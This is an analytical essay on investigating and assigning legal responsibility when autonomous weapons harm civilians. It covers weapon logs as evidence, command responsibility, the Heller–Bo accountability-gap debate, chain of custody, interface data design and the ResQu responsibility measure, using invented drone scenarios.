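The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches (the most serious violations) and bring them before a court. States must also suppress lesser violations, for example through military discipline. According to Bo and colleagues, a state that fails to investigate alleged serious violations breaks its own obligations.

US policy requires commanders who learn of a possible violation to report it immediately, and the armed forces to investigate every reportable incident thoroughly. The *Department of Defense Law of War Manual* (2015, last updated in 2023) also requires contractors who accompany the forces to report possible violations. That would include a manufacturer's technician who finds evidence of one in a weapon's log.

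The treaties do not set out how to investigate. In 2014 the Geneva Academy, a research centre for the law of armed conflict, began a project to clarify this, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) joined it in 2017. The ICRC's *Guidelines on investigating violations of IHL*, published in 2019, contain 16 guidelines with commentary. They cover the whole process, from recording information and identifying incidents that need investigation to the structure and procedures of the investigating body. Under the guidelines, investigations of possible war crimes should be independent, impartial, thorough and prompt. The guidelines are not binding, so states can still decide how much evidence is enough.

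An inquiry also needs something to prompt it. A drone without a radio cannot report that it has hit a tractor, as a pilot might, so the first news may come from the farmer's neighbours. Bo and colleagues note that some states have permanent channels for outside reports, and that the United States investigates those it considers credible. Investigators should not dismiss the neighbours' report just because the log shows no attack at that place and time, since logs can omit events.

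Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation. Just Security distinguishes between a risk that commanders foresaw and could lawfully accept, harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that people could have foreseen and prevented. The last may be a violation. With an autonomous weapon, it is harder to tell what people could have foreseen, because the user may not know exactly when, where or against whom the weapon will use force.

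### What a log can and cannot prove

Logs are the best evidence of the order of events. If the clocks were synchronized, the record of the bus incident can prove that the operator pressed stop too late. It can show which target list the drone carried, who approved the search area and whether a warning about an old no-strike list appeared before launch. Logs can also show that witnesses were mistaken, as the *Vincennes* tapes did for those who said the airliner was descending.

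Logs are much weaker evidence of what people understood than of what the system showed them. A screen recording can prove that a warning appeared, but not that the operator took it seriously. Investigators have to look for other evidence, such as training records, earlier incidents and what the operator said at the time. An operator asking "Is that a bus?" on the radio recording would be better evidence of what they understood than any list of what the screen displayed.

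Investigators also cannot tell from a log alone whether the expected harm was excessive. Suppose planners estimated that an attack would kill two civilians, and it killed 12 because a bus arrived during the dive. The legal test depends on what the commander expected, so the higher death toll does not by itself make the attack unlawful. The log can prove what the estimate was and when the bus appeared, but it does not contain the target's military value, and the law has no formula for weighing that value against civilian lives. Investigators need the military plan and the commander's explanation, and must then judge whether a reasonable commander could have accepted the risk. Earlier logs may help. If planners had estimated two deaths in each of five previous attacks and about 12 people had died each time, the commander had good reason to distrust the sixth estimate.

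### Intent, recklessness and command responsibility

A person who aims an attack at civilians acts with intent. One who knowingly takes a serious risk of hitting civilians without justification is reckless, and one who fails to notice a risk they should have noticed is negligent. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Heller (2023), a professor of international law, explains that recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding. An honest mistake, even a grossly negligent one, rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness. In Heller's example, a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance believing it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime.

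The same log can fit three different states of mind. Suppose it contains the label "armoured vehicle, 0.93", a clear picture of a tractor and no stop command. An operator who recognised the farmer and wanted them dead had intent, one who thought the target might well be a tractor and let the drone continue was reckless, and one who trusted the label made a mistake. Even the operator with intent might have a defence, because Bo and colleagues report that the law is unsettled on whether a person can commit a war crime by omission, in this case by not pressing stop.

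Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. A military commander is liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior, such as a manager at a software company, is liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded clear information. Prosecutors do not always have to name the subordinate. Heller cites the *Orić* case, in which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control.

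Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and nearly all legal scholars agree that a machine does not count as a subordinate. If the operator made an honest mistake, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. The commander could still be personally liable. For example, a commander who has read reports of three mistaken attacks on tractors and orders a fourth launch with the same classifier may be reckless.

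The investigation of the Kunduz hospital attack produced a detailed chronology but did not lead to a criminal trial. It found that people had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the gunship's crew did not know they were firing at a hospital. In 2016 US Central Command announced administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people.

Prosecuting a weapon's developers would be harder still. The most suitable charge is usually aiding a war crime, but Bo and colleagues point out that the Rome Statute requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who knew that the classifier misidentified tractors and kept quiet probably had no such purpose. Prosecutors would also have to connect the engineer's work to an armed conflict that may have begun years later, and show that the work contributed substantially to the crime. If the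 work was divided among many teams, perhaps no single engineer knew enough to be guilty.

### The accountability gap

Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. Crootof (2016) warns in *War Torts* that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no one would be criminally liable. *War Torts* explains that under existing law, the person who deployed the weapon would be liable only if they intended the civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and used the weapon anyway. Other critics add the problem of "many hands", in which programmers, weapons reviewers, commanders and operators can all blame one another.

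Heller accepts that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap but argues that it justifies a ban only if it is larger than the gap in ordinary warfare. Nobody is guilty either when a reliable cruise missile malfunctions, or when dozens of civilians reach an ammunition depot while a rocket is already on its way. Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

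Heller thinks "many hands" could help prosecutors, because only one of the people involved needs to have had guilty knowledge. Heller's example is a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of police. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer did, so Heller argues that a court could convict the programmer of aiding a war crime. That is doubtful, because a person normally aids a crime that someone else commits, and the officer committed none. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would also have to prove the programmer's purpose. They could argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through an unwitting officer, but they would then need to prove the programmer's own intent and knowledge.

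Heller's test compares how often people and machines make errors for which nobody is guilty, so it leaves out the number of attacks. Suppose human crews make 20 such errors in 1,000 attacks and autonomous weapons make 10. If the weapons are so cheap that an army launches 5,000 attacks, the number of errors rises from 20 to 50, although each attack is safer. Heller could answer that people decide to launch the extra attacks and can be held to account for that decision. But if each attack looked lawful when the commander ordered it, criminal law would offer little basis for holding anyone responsible for the total.

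In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to Heller, Bo agrees that ordinary warfare already leaves many civilian deaths unpunished but does not accept that this is inevitable. Bo also argues that human and machine errors cannot be neatly separated. People label the training data, software proposes a target and a person approves it, perhaps within seconds, so one error leads to the next. The person who approves the target may make the final mistake only because earlier faults made it unavoidable.

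Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which control had shifted to automation while the blame stayed with the pilot. The same could happen to a drone operator, because a log entry such as "No stop command received" is much easier to explain in court than a gap in the training data.

Bo expects criminal cases to depend more on failures to supervise or stop a weapon, and on whether people could foresee the risk. If the software is opaque, it may be impossible to prove what caused the harm. These are predictions, because when Bo replied, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

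In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) answers Bo and other critics but does not return to the accountability gap. He defends comparing machines with people and argues that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon bears the burden of proving that, in the situation concerned, it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. Bo objects that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller points to psychological experiments and to data on how accurately soldiers shoot, but the shooting data does not show whether they aimed at the right target. A state could meet the burden more convincingly if it recorded attacks by crewed aircraft and remotely piloted drones as carefully as those by autonomous weapons.

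Heller is right that a gap in criminal liability does not by itself justify a ban. But Bo's account is more useful to investigators because it directs them to the whole chain of errors, not only the last person's. Just Security likewise expects incidents involving AI to result more often from collective failures, such as poor training or testing, than from one person's misconduct, and urges states to consider state responsibility as well as war crimes.

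Crootof's proposed "war torts" would hold states responsible for serious violations even if nobody is criminally guilty. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* proposes a way to assign accountability when forensic evidence is unreliable and no individual can answer for a death. Either scheme could compensate the farmer's family, but a payment from the treasury would put little pressure on the people who kept a bad classifier in service.

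### From the weapon to the courtroom

After a suspected violation, the unit should preserve the evidence by locking the log, setting aside the console and any remains of the drone, and suspending software updates, since a routine update could erase the version in use at the time. Investigators should also collect evidence that the armed force did not create, such as fragments, phone videos and satellite images.

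Investigators then need a chain of custody, which is a list of everyone who held each item, when they held it and what they did with it. ULAG (2026), a guide from the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group, includes a sample chain-of-custody form and guidelines on battlefield evidence. Suppose a technician removes a drone's memory at 11:15 and an investigator signs for it at 14:00. If nobody can account for the time in between, a defence lawyer will ask whether someone altered the log. A digital fingerprint made at 11:15 and sent outside the unit would show whether the log had changed since then. Examiners should then work on copies and leave the original untouched.

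Authentication means showing that the evidence is what the party presenting it says it is. A matching digital fingerprint helps, but the court also needs a witness who can explain how the recorder works, how far off its clock was and what faults it is known to have. The defence may want its own expert to rerun the classifier, but the expert would need access to it, and the armed force has probably classified it as secret.

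Judges can protect secret material by reading it in private, admitting only lawyers with security clearance or ordering a summary. A summary might reveal that the camera could tell a tractor from a tank at 600 metres without giving its maximum range. But the defendant must be able to see evidence that could help the defence. In 2008 judges at the International Criminal Court halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, for several months because prosecutors had accepted more than 200 documents on condition of confidentiality and could not show them to the defence. An armed force that handed over intact logs on similar terms could also stall a trial.

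### When the armed force holds the only record

The armed force under investigation often holds the log, the software and the keys, so it can influence the result without forging anything. It might release one log in which the classifier mistook a tractor for a tank and withhold three others like it, making a recurring fault look like an isolated accident. It can also withhold the findings altogether. As of late September, the Pentagon had not released those of its Minab inquiry. Bo and colleagues write that states rarely share details of their investigations and that the public may have little oversight of them. Just Security notes that critics have accused states of concluding too readily that an incident was an accident.

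Outside investigators usually need the state's permission. After the Kunduz attack, Doctors Without Borders asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under the First Additional Protocol. The commission offered its services but could not begin without the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, which it never received.

Having an independent body store the records would be a smaller step than holding an independent inquiry. The body could keep encrypted copies, with the decryption key split among several holders so that none could use it alone. In a simplified example, the key is the number 7, hidden in the line y = 7 + 4x. The armed force receives the point (1, 11), a judge receives (2, 15) and an inspector receives (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the value of y at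 x = 0. One of them alone cannot, because a line through a single point could have any value there. Real systems use the same idea with much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

The judge and the inspector could then open a record despite the armed force's objections, but neither could leak it alone. The force would object that every additional copy gives enemy spies another target, and that allies might stop sharing intelligence if outsiders could read it. Delaying access doesn't fully solve the problem, since a log from last year may reveal the weaknesses of a classifier still in use. These are good reasons to keep the full record inside the country, with people who have security clearance, and to give international bodies only fingerprints, but they don't justify letting the armed force alone decide whether anyone may look. The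 split key would add little, however, in a country whose judges answer to the government.

### Safety testimony and criminal blame

Under international civil aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. The rules restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements for other purposes, although an authority can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm. A pilot who fears prison may not admit misreading an alert, and the next crew may then misread it too. Many countries also have a permanent investigative body that is independent of the airlines.

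The US Air Force divides its own crash investigations in a similar way. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate accident investigation gathers its own testimony for public release. Both can use factual material such as flight data.

Confidential interviews with a safety board would suit many failures of autonomous weapons. In the second Patriot shootdown, engineers needed to learn that the officer who ordered the launchers to ready had meant only to prepare them. But a state has a duty to prosecute grave breaches, so it cannot promise suspects that they will avoid trial if they talk to the board. It should promise only to keep their statements from prosecutors. Prosecutors would still receive the log and could question the same people separately, subject to the usual right to remain silent.

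Keeping the safety inquiry separate from the criminal one is difficult. In 2007 guards from the private security company Blackwater killed at least 14 civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square. The guards had to give statements to the US State Department to keep their jobs, and in 2009 a judge dismissed the criminal charges because prosecutors had used those statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and a jury convicted four guards in 2014. Prosecutors in a weapons case could reduce the risk of dismissal by sealing a copy of their evidence before the safety interviews begin, which would prove that they already had it.

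The two aims conflict in cases of recklessness. Suppose the operator tells the safety board, "I thought it might be a tractor, but the system seemed sure." Engineers need to know this, because it means that the operator had doubts but didn't stop the attack because of what the display showed. But the statement is also close to a confession. If it stays confidential, as promised, prosecutors will have to prove the operator's doubt in some other way, perhaps from a remark on the radio recording, and they may fail.

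## One engagement divided between operator, command centre and record

An inquiry can use only the data that designers decided to keep, often years before the attack. In 2021 an independent group of experts published a report on autonomous weapons under the auspices of the standards body of IEEE, the international engineers' association. Among other things, the group asked how to design interfaces and who should receive which of a weapon's data. Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek (2021), in *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems*, describe the report as ten roughly sequential steps. Clear technical definitions come early because legal obligations depend on them, and guidelines for design, testing and operation depend on those obligations.

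IEEE's follow-up white paper on defence systems, *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (October 2024), is meant to help people determine who is responsible and accountable at every stage of a system's life. That includes the designer who leaves a warning off a screen as well as the operator who never sees it. It is easier to judge who should see which information for a single engagement than in general.

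### An ambulance and a lost link

The drone from the earlier examples is searching its four-kilometre square for armoured vehicles. Its video reaches the operator's console two seconds late, and the console forwards shorter messages to the command centre over the 250-kilobit link. The drone gives 30 seconds' notice of an attack, then dives for 20 seconds unless the operator stops it. Its blast reaches 50 metres. If another vehicle comes near, the drone warns the operator but does not break off the attack by itself. All the figures are invented.

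| Time | What happens | What the operator's screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The drone scores a vehicle at 0.94 as armoured and gives notice that it will dive at 10:14:30 | Two seconds later, the picture, the label and a countdown |
| 10:14:08 | An ambulance enters the area 500 metres from the vehicle and drives towards it at 15 metres a second. The classifier has no label for ambulances and calls it a truck | Two seconds later, a small pale shape near the edge of the picture |
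| 10:14:12 | The link fails | "Link lost" and the last picture, taken at 10:14:10 |
| 10:14:13 | After tracking the ambulance for five seconds, the drone issues a warning that it will reach the blast area | No change |
| 10:14:20 | Dust hides part of the target. Its score falls to 0.81, and the drone cancels the dive | No change |
| 10:14:38 | The ambulance enters the blast area and soon stops beside the target | No change |
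| 10:14:41 | The dust has cleared, and the target's score has been above 0.90 for 30 pictures in a row | No change |
| 10:14:52 | The link returns | Two seconds later, the current picture, with the ambulance beside the target |

The outcome depends on what the drone may do at 10:14:41. The directive in the earlier example let it start attacks for up to two minutes after its last contact, which covers the whole outage. If the first notice still counts, the drone dives at once and strikes at 10:15:01. A stop command takes three seconds to work, so the operator has four seconds, from 10:14:54 to 10:14:58, to see the ambulance, understand what it is and press the button. The operator in the bus example needed nine seconds for those steps.

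A safer rule would cancel the notice along with the dive. The drone would then have to send a new notice over a working link and wait another 30 seconds, which gives the operator plenty of time to stop it. However, an enemy who can jam the link for a few seconds at a time can keep postponing the attack.

Puscas's study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three ways to control an autonomous weapon: its settings, the environment in which people use it, and human–machine interaction during use. The outage removes only the interaction. The settings and the area still limit the weapon, but the commander chose both before anyone knew about the ambulance.

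### Twelve items of data

The table divides the engagement's data among the three channels. "At once" means as soon as a working link allows.

| Data | Operator | Command centre | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an intended attack | Sees it at once | At once | The notice and the times of sending, receipt and display |
| Current picture of the target, with its age | Sees it at once | A still picture a few seconds later | Exact copies of the pictures that satisfied the rule, and compressed video of the rest |
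| Confidence score while it stays above the limit | Can request it | After the mission | Every score |
| Fall of the score below the limit | Sees it at once, as "identification lost" | At once | Every score and the picture behind it |
| Other vehicle or person heading for the blast area | Sees it at once, in a box without a label | At once | Position, label and pictures |
| Time left to stop the attack | Sees it at once | With the notice | The countdown as the screen showed it |
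| State of the link | Sees it at once | At once | Separate logs from both ends |
| Stop command and the drone's confirmation | Sees them at once | At once | The time of each step |
| Outside report of an ambulance in the area | Sees it at once | First, from the caller | The report and the time staff passed it on |
| Dates of the no-strike list and area boundary | Sees them before launch, can request them later | Before launch | Exact copies of both |
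| Highlight of what drove the label | Does not see it | After the mission, if engineers produce one | The picture and classifier needed to produce it |
| Operator's clicks and eye movements | Does not see them | Only through an inquiry | A sealed file on the console |

Unless engineers have calibrated the classifier for this area, hiding the score of 0.94 withholds very little information from the operator, and the enlarged picture is better evidence. But a fall from 0.94 to 0.81 is informative even if neither figure is well calibrated, because something about the vehicle or the view has changed. With the score hidden, the operator may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the label is right. A layered display reduces that risk only if the operator opens the score.

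The box around the ambulance has no label because the only one available, "truck", is wrong and would give the operator a reason to look away. The text "unidentified vehicle, 25 seconds from blast area" would prompt them to look at it. Unlabelled boxes would soon fill the screen in a busy street, so the software should draw them only around vehicles and people likely to be in the blast area at impact.

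The command centre gets a still picture instead of video because the notice and any warnings have priority on its link. Its staff may know something that the drone's camera cannot show. If a hospital has phoned to say that an ambulance is on its way, that message is more useful to the operator than a better picture of the target, and staff should be able to put it on the operator's screen without waiting for someone to answer the radio.

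The operator's eye movements are the hardest case. Live access to this data would show the command centre when an operator was exhausted or looking elsewhere. But Longo warns that employers may later use data collected to detect fatigue for ranking, promotion or discipline, and that subordinates can hardly refuse consent. Software trained on typical operators may also misread people whose attention works differently. The command centre can learn much the same about overload from the number of unanswered alerts, without monitoring the operator's eyes.

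### One source or separate channels

Engineers can build these three channels in two ways. In the first, the drone and console write every event to one common log, and filters select what the operator, the command centre and the investigators receive. In the second, each channel produces its own data. The console might draw boxes with its own software, the drone's radio might generate the notices, and a recorder might save images directly from the camera.

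Filters can create contradictions between accounts drawn from the same source. For example, the warning of 10:14:13 is in the drone's log but never reached the console. After the mission, the command centre's summary counts "one warning issued", while the recording of the operator's screen shows none. Both are correct, but someone who read only the summary would conclude that the operator ignored a warning.

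Correcting the log can do more damage, because it can change the record of what the operator saw. Suppose an engineer later changes the log's label for the second vehicle from "truck" to "ambulance". If the replay software redraws the operator's screen from the corrected log, it will show the word "ambulance" at 10:14:10, when the operator saw only a pale shape. The log should therefore keep the old entry and add the correction as a new one, with its own date and author. Even then, no filter can fix an error in the common source. If the drone has the wrong position, all three accounts will contain the same error.

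Separate channels make that kind of false agreement less likely, and one may preserve an event that another missed. They also differ more often for innocent reasons. When the ambulance stops beside the target, the drone's software may still track two vehicles while the console's software merges them into one. The drone's log then shows a second vehicle near the target that is missing from the command centre's log.

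A shared event identifier helps investigators match the entries. The drone, number 5 in its unit, could label the target event 5-17 and its two planned attacks 5-17-1 and 5-17-2. Every notice, warning and stop command would carry the relevant number. Without it, someone might read a stop command sent at 10:14:57 as a late answer to the first notice. Because each identifier starts with the drone's number, two drones that are out of contact cannot use the same one. Nobody should reuse an identifier during the mission, since a reused track number may have contributed to the confusion aboard the *Vincennes*.

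Each message also needs separate times for when it was created, sent, received and displayed. The warning of 10:14:13 would have a creation time but blanks for receipt and display, which shows that the operator never saw it. Without clock corrections, a console running three seconds slow would record the ambulance appearing on screen one second before the link returned.

Identifiers show only that both entries concern the same event, so investigators still need the pictures to determine whether there were one or two vehicles. A mixed design is probably best, with one event list that nobody can overwrite and independent logs on the console and at the command centre of what each received, so that investigators don't have to rely only on the drone's record of the messages it sent.

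### What looks obvious afterwards

Suppose the commander had allowed the attack during the outage and the drone had killed the ambulance's crew. An investigator could pause the full-quality picture from 10:14:10, enlarge the pale shape and find a red cross on the roof. The log would also show that the software had predicted the ambulance's path 48 seconds before impact. After seeing both, the investigator would find it hard to believe that the operator could have missed the ambulance.

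Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of events such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had been told a particular outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Telling investigators to ignore the red cross is therefore unlikely to be enough.

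A better safeguard is to start with what the operator saw. Investigators could show the screen recording, at its original speed, to 20 trained operators who do not know what happened, mixed in with recordings of uneventful attacks. If 18 of them stop the attack in time, investigators should ask why this operator did not, but if only two do, they should first seek an explanation for the display and the two-minute permission. The test is imperfect because people who know they are being tested look harder than people four hours into a shift.

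Longo recommends recording both the outcomes and the reasons available to people at the time, and using logs to learn as well as to assign blame. Reviewers should distinguish between an operator who was overloaded, one who knowingly broke a rule, and one who reasonably disagreed with the rule.

### Warnings that protect the institution

After such an attack, the easiest change is to add a warning. The console might display "Confirm that no protected vehicles are near the target" before every dive, with a button to press. An operator looking at a frozen picture cannot confirm that. If they press the button to clear the screen, the log will contain a confirmation that helps the armed force's lawyers but would not have protected the ambulance.

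Designers should add a warning only if they can name the action it makes possible and show that there is time for it. During the outage, a more useful message would be "You cannot stop this drone until the link returns". An operator who reads this would know to call the command centre or the operator of another drone, who may have a view of the target. The message would also be awkward for the institution, because it puts on record that the operator, who was supposed to be in control, could not stop the drone.

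The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technical system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them in a confusing situation with little warning.

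Assigning a supervisor is not enough to prevent this. Longo cites Sterz and colleagues, who hold that effective oversight requires the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The ambulance's operator lacked the first two for 40 seconds. Longo also cites Green's argument that requiring a human in the loop may encourage rubber-stamping and move responsibility from designers and institutions to front-line staff.

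The concept describes a pattern and does not clear anyone of blame. An operator who was watching a film on a phone is responsible for that, even if the display was poor. But the concept does suggest checking whether the record covers senior people as closely as junior ones. NSCAI, a commission on AI that the US Congress set up, listed detailed auditing of operators and "their command chains" among the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. But the console may log every click while the reasons for the two-minute permission go unrecorded and only the commander can recall them. An inquiry based on that record will learn far more about the operator's mistakes than the commander's.

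### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person adds to what the machine has already determined. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For two possible outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula is:

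H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

In their weapon example, Y is the machine's classification of an object and Z is whether an attack follows. The human share is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known, divided by the total uncertainty about Z:

Human share = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

Suppose a machine classifies 500 of 1,000 objects as targets. The operator makes the final decision and follows the machine's classification 90% of the time, whether or not it is "target". The weapon therefore attacks 450 of the objects classified as targets and 50 of the others. Any given object has an even chance of being attacked, so H(Z), the uncertainty about whether it is attacked, is one bit. Someone who knows the machine's classification can predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The human share is this remainder divided by H(Z), or 47%.

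| How often the operator follows the machine | Remaining uncertainty, in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 1 | 100% |

One problem with this measure is that an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has full responsibility (last row), because nothing about the outcome comes from the machine. Another is that an operator who studies every picture and finds the machine right each time scores zero (first row), the same as one who approves everything without looking.

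Douer and Meyer exclude the coin-tosser from their calculations by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and combines its output with independent evidence. They then vary sensitivity, or how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from look-alikes. The human share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. The share is between 40% and 60% if the two are equally good, and between 60% and 80% if they are equally poor, because the person has little reason to defer to a poor machine.

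The human share also depends on how far the operator's values differ from the designers'. An operator who is much more worried about killing civilians than the designers were will overrule even a very accurate machine. In one calculation, where the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, the human share was under 10% when both used similar thresholds for attacking. It rose to between 40% and 50% when the thresholds differed by a factor of more than ten.

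An operator who sees only the machine's label has nothing to add to it, whatever their formal role. A live picture gives them some independent evidence. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading and may expose people to unjustified liability and self-blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

The measure is not suitable for judging the ambulance case. It ignores time, so it can give the same share to an operator who must approve an attack and one who can only veto it. During the outage, a weapon that needed approval would have held fire, while one that attacks unless vetoed would have attacked. The measure also averages over many engagements and assumes that the operator and the machine stay the same throughout, but an operator can tire and a classifier can keep learning.

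An older model that Douer and Meyer discuss does apply to single events. It sets a person's responsibility at 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference. The commander who permitted attacks during the outage scores 1, because refusing would have saved the ambulance with nothing else changed. The operator also scores 1, because pressing stop between 10:14:54 and 10:14:58 would have saved it. The formula does not account for whether a person could reasonably have pressed stop within those four seconds.

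Criminal liability depends on what people knew, intended or had a duty to do, which neither calculation includes. An operator whose average share is 8% would still be fully to blame if they recognised the ambulance and deliberately let the drone hit it. A court also cannot tell from a low share who is answerable for the rest.

### Operators who know they are recorded

Longo's point that operators act with a later review in mind comes from a survey of the literature, not an experiment. Research on automation bias provides some experimental evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation bias errors in a simulated flight task when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, by some of the same researchers, imposing accountability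 from outside made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

These experiments tested accountability, which involves more than being recorded. Police body cameras are a closer parallel to recording alone. In a randomised trial with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, cameras had no statistically significant effect on the use of force or on complaints, although an earlier and much smaller trial in Rialto, California, had found a large reduction in force. Neither result applies directly to drone operators because, unlike police officers, they do not meet the people they record.

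Recording alone probably won't make operators more careful. How reviewers use the recordings may matter more. If they ask only about slow or missed attacks, operators have a reason to let doubtful ones continue. If reviewers also examine a random sample of successful attacks and credit operators who stop an attack for a good reason, even when the target turns out to be an enemy tank, stopping an attack is less risky for operators' careers.
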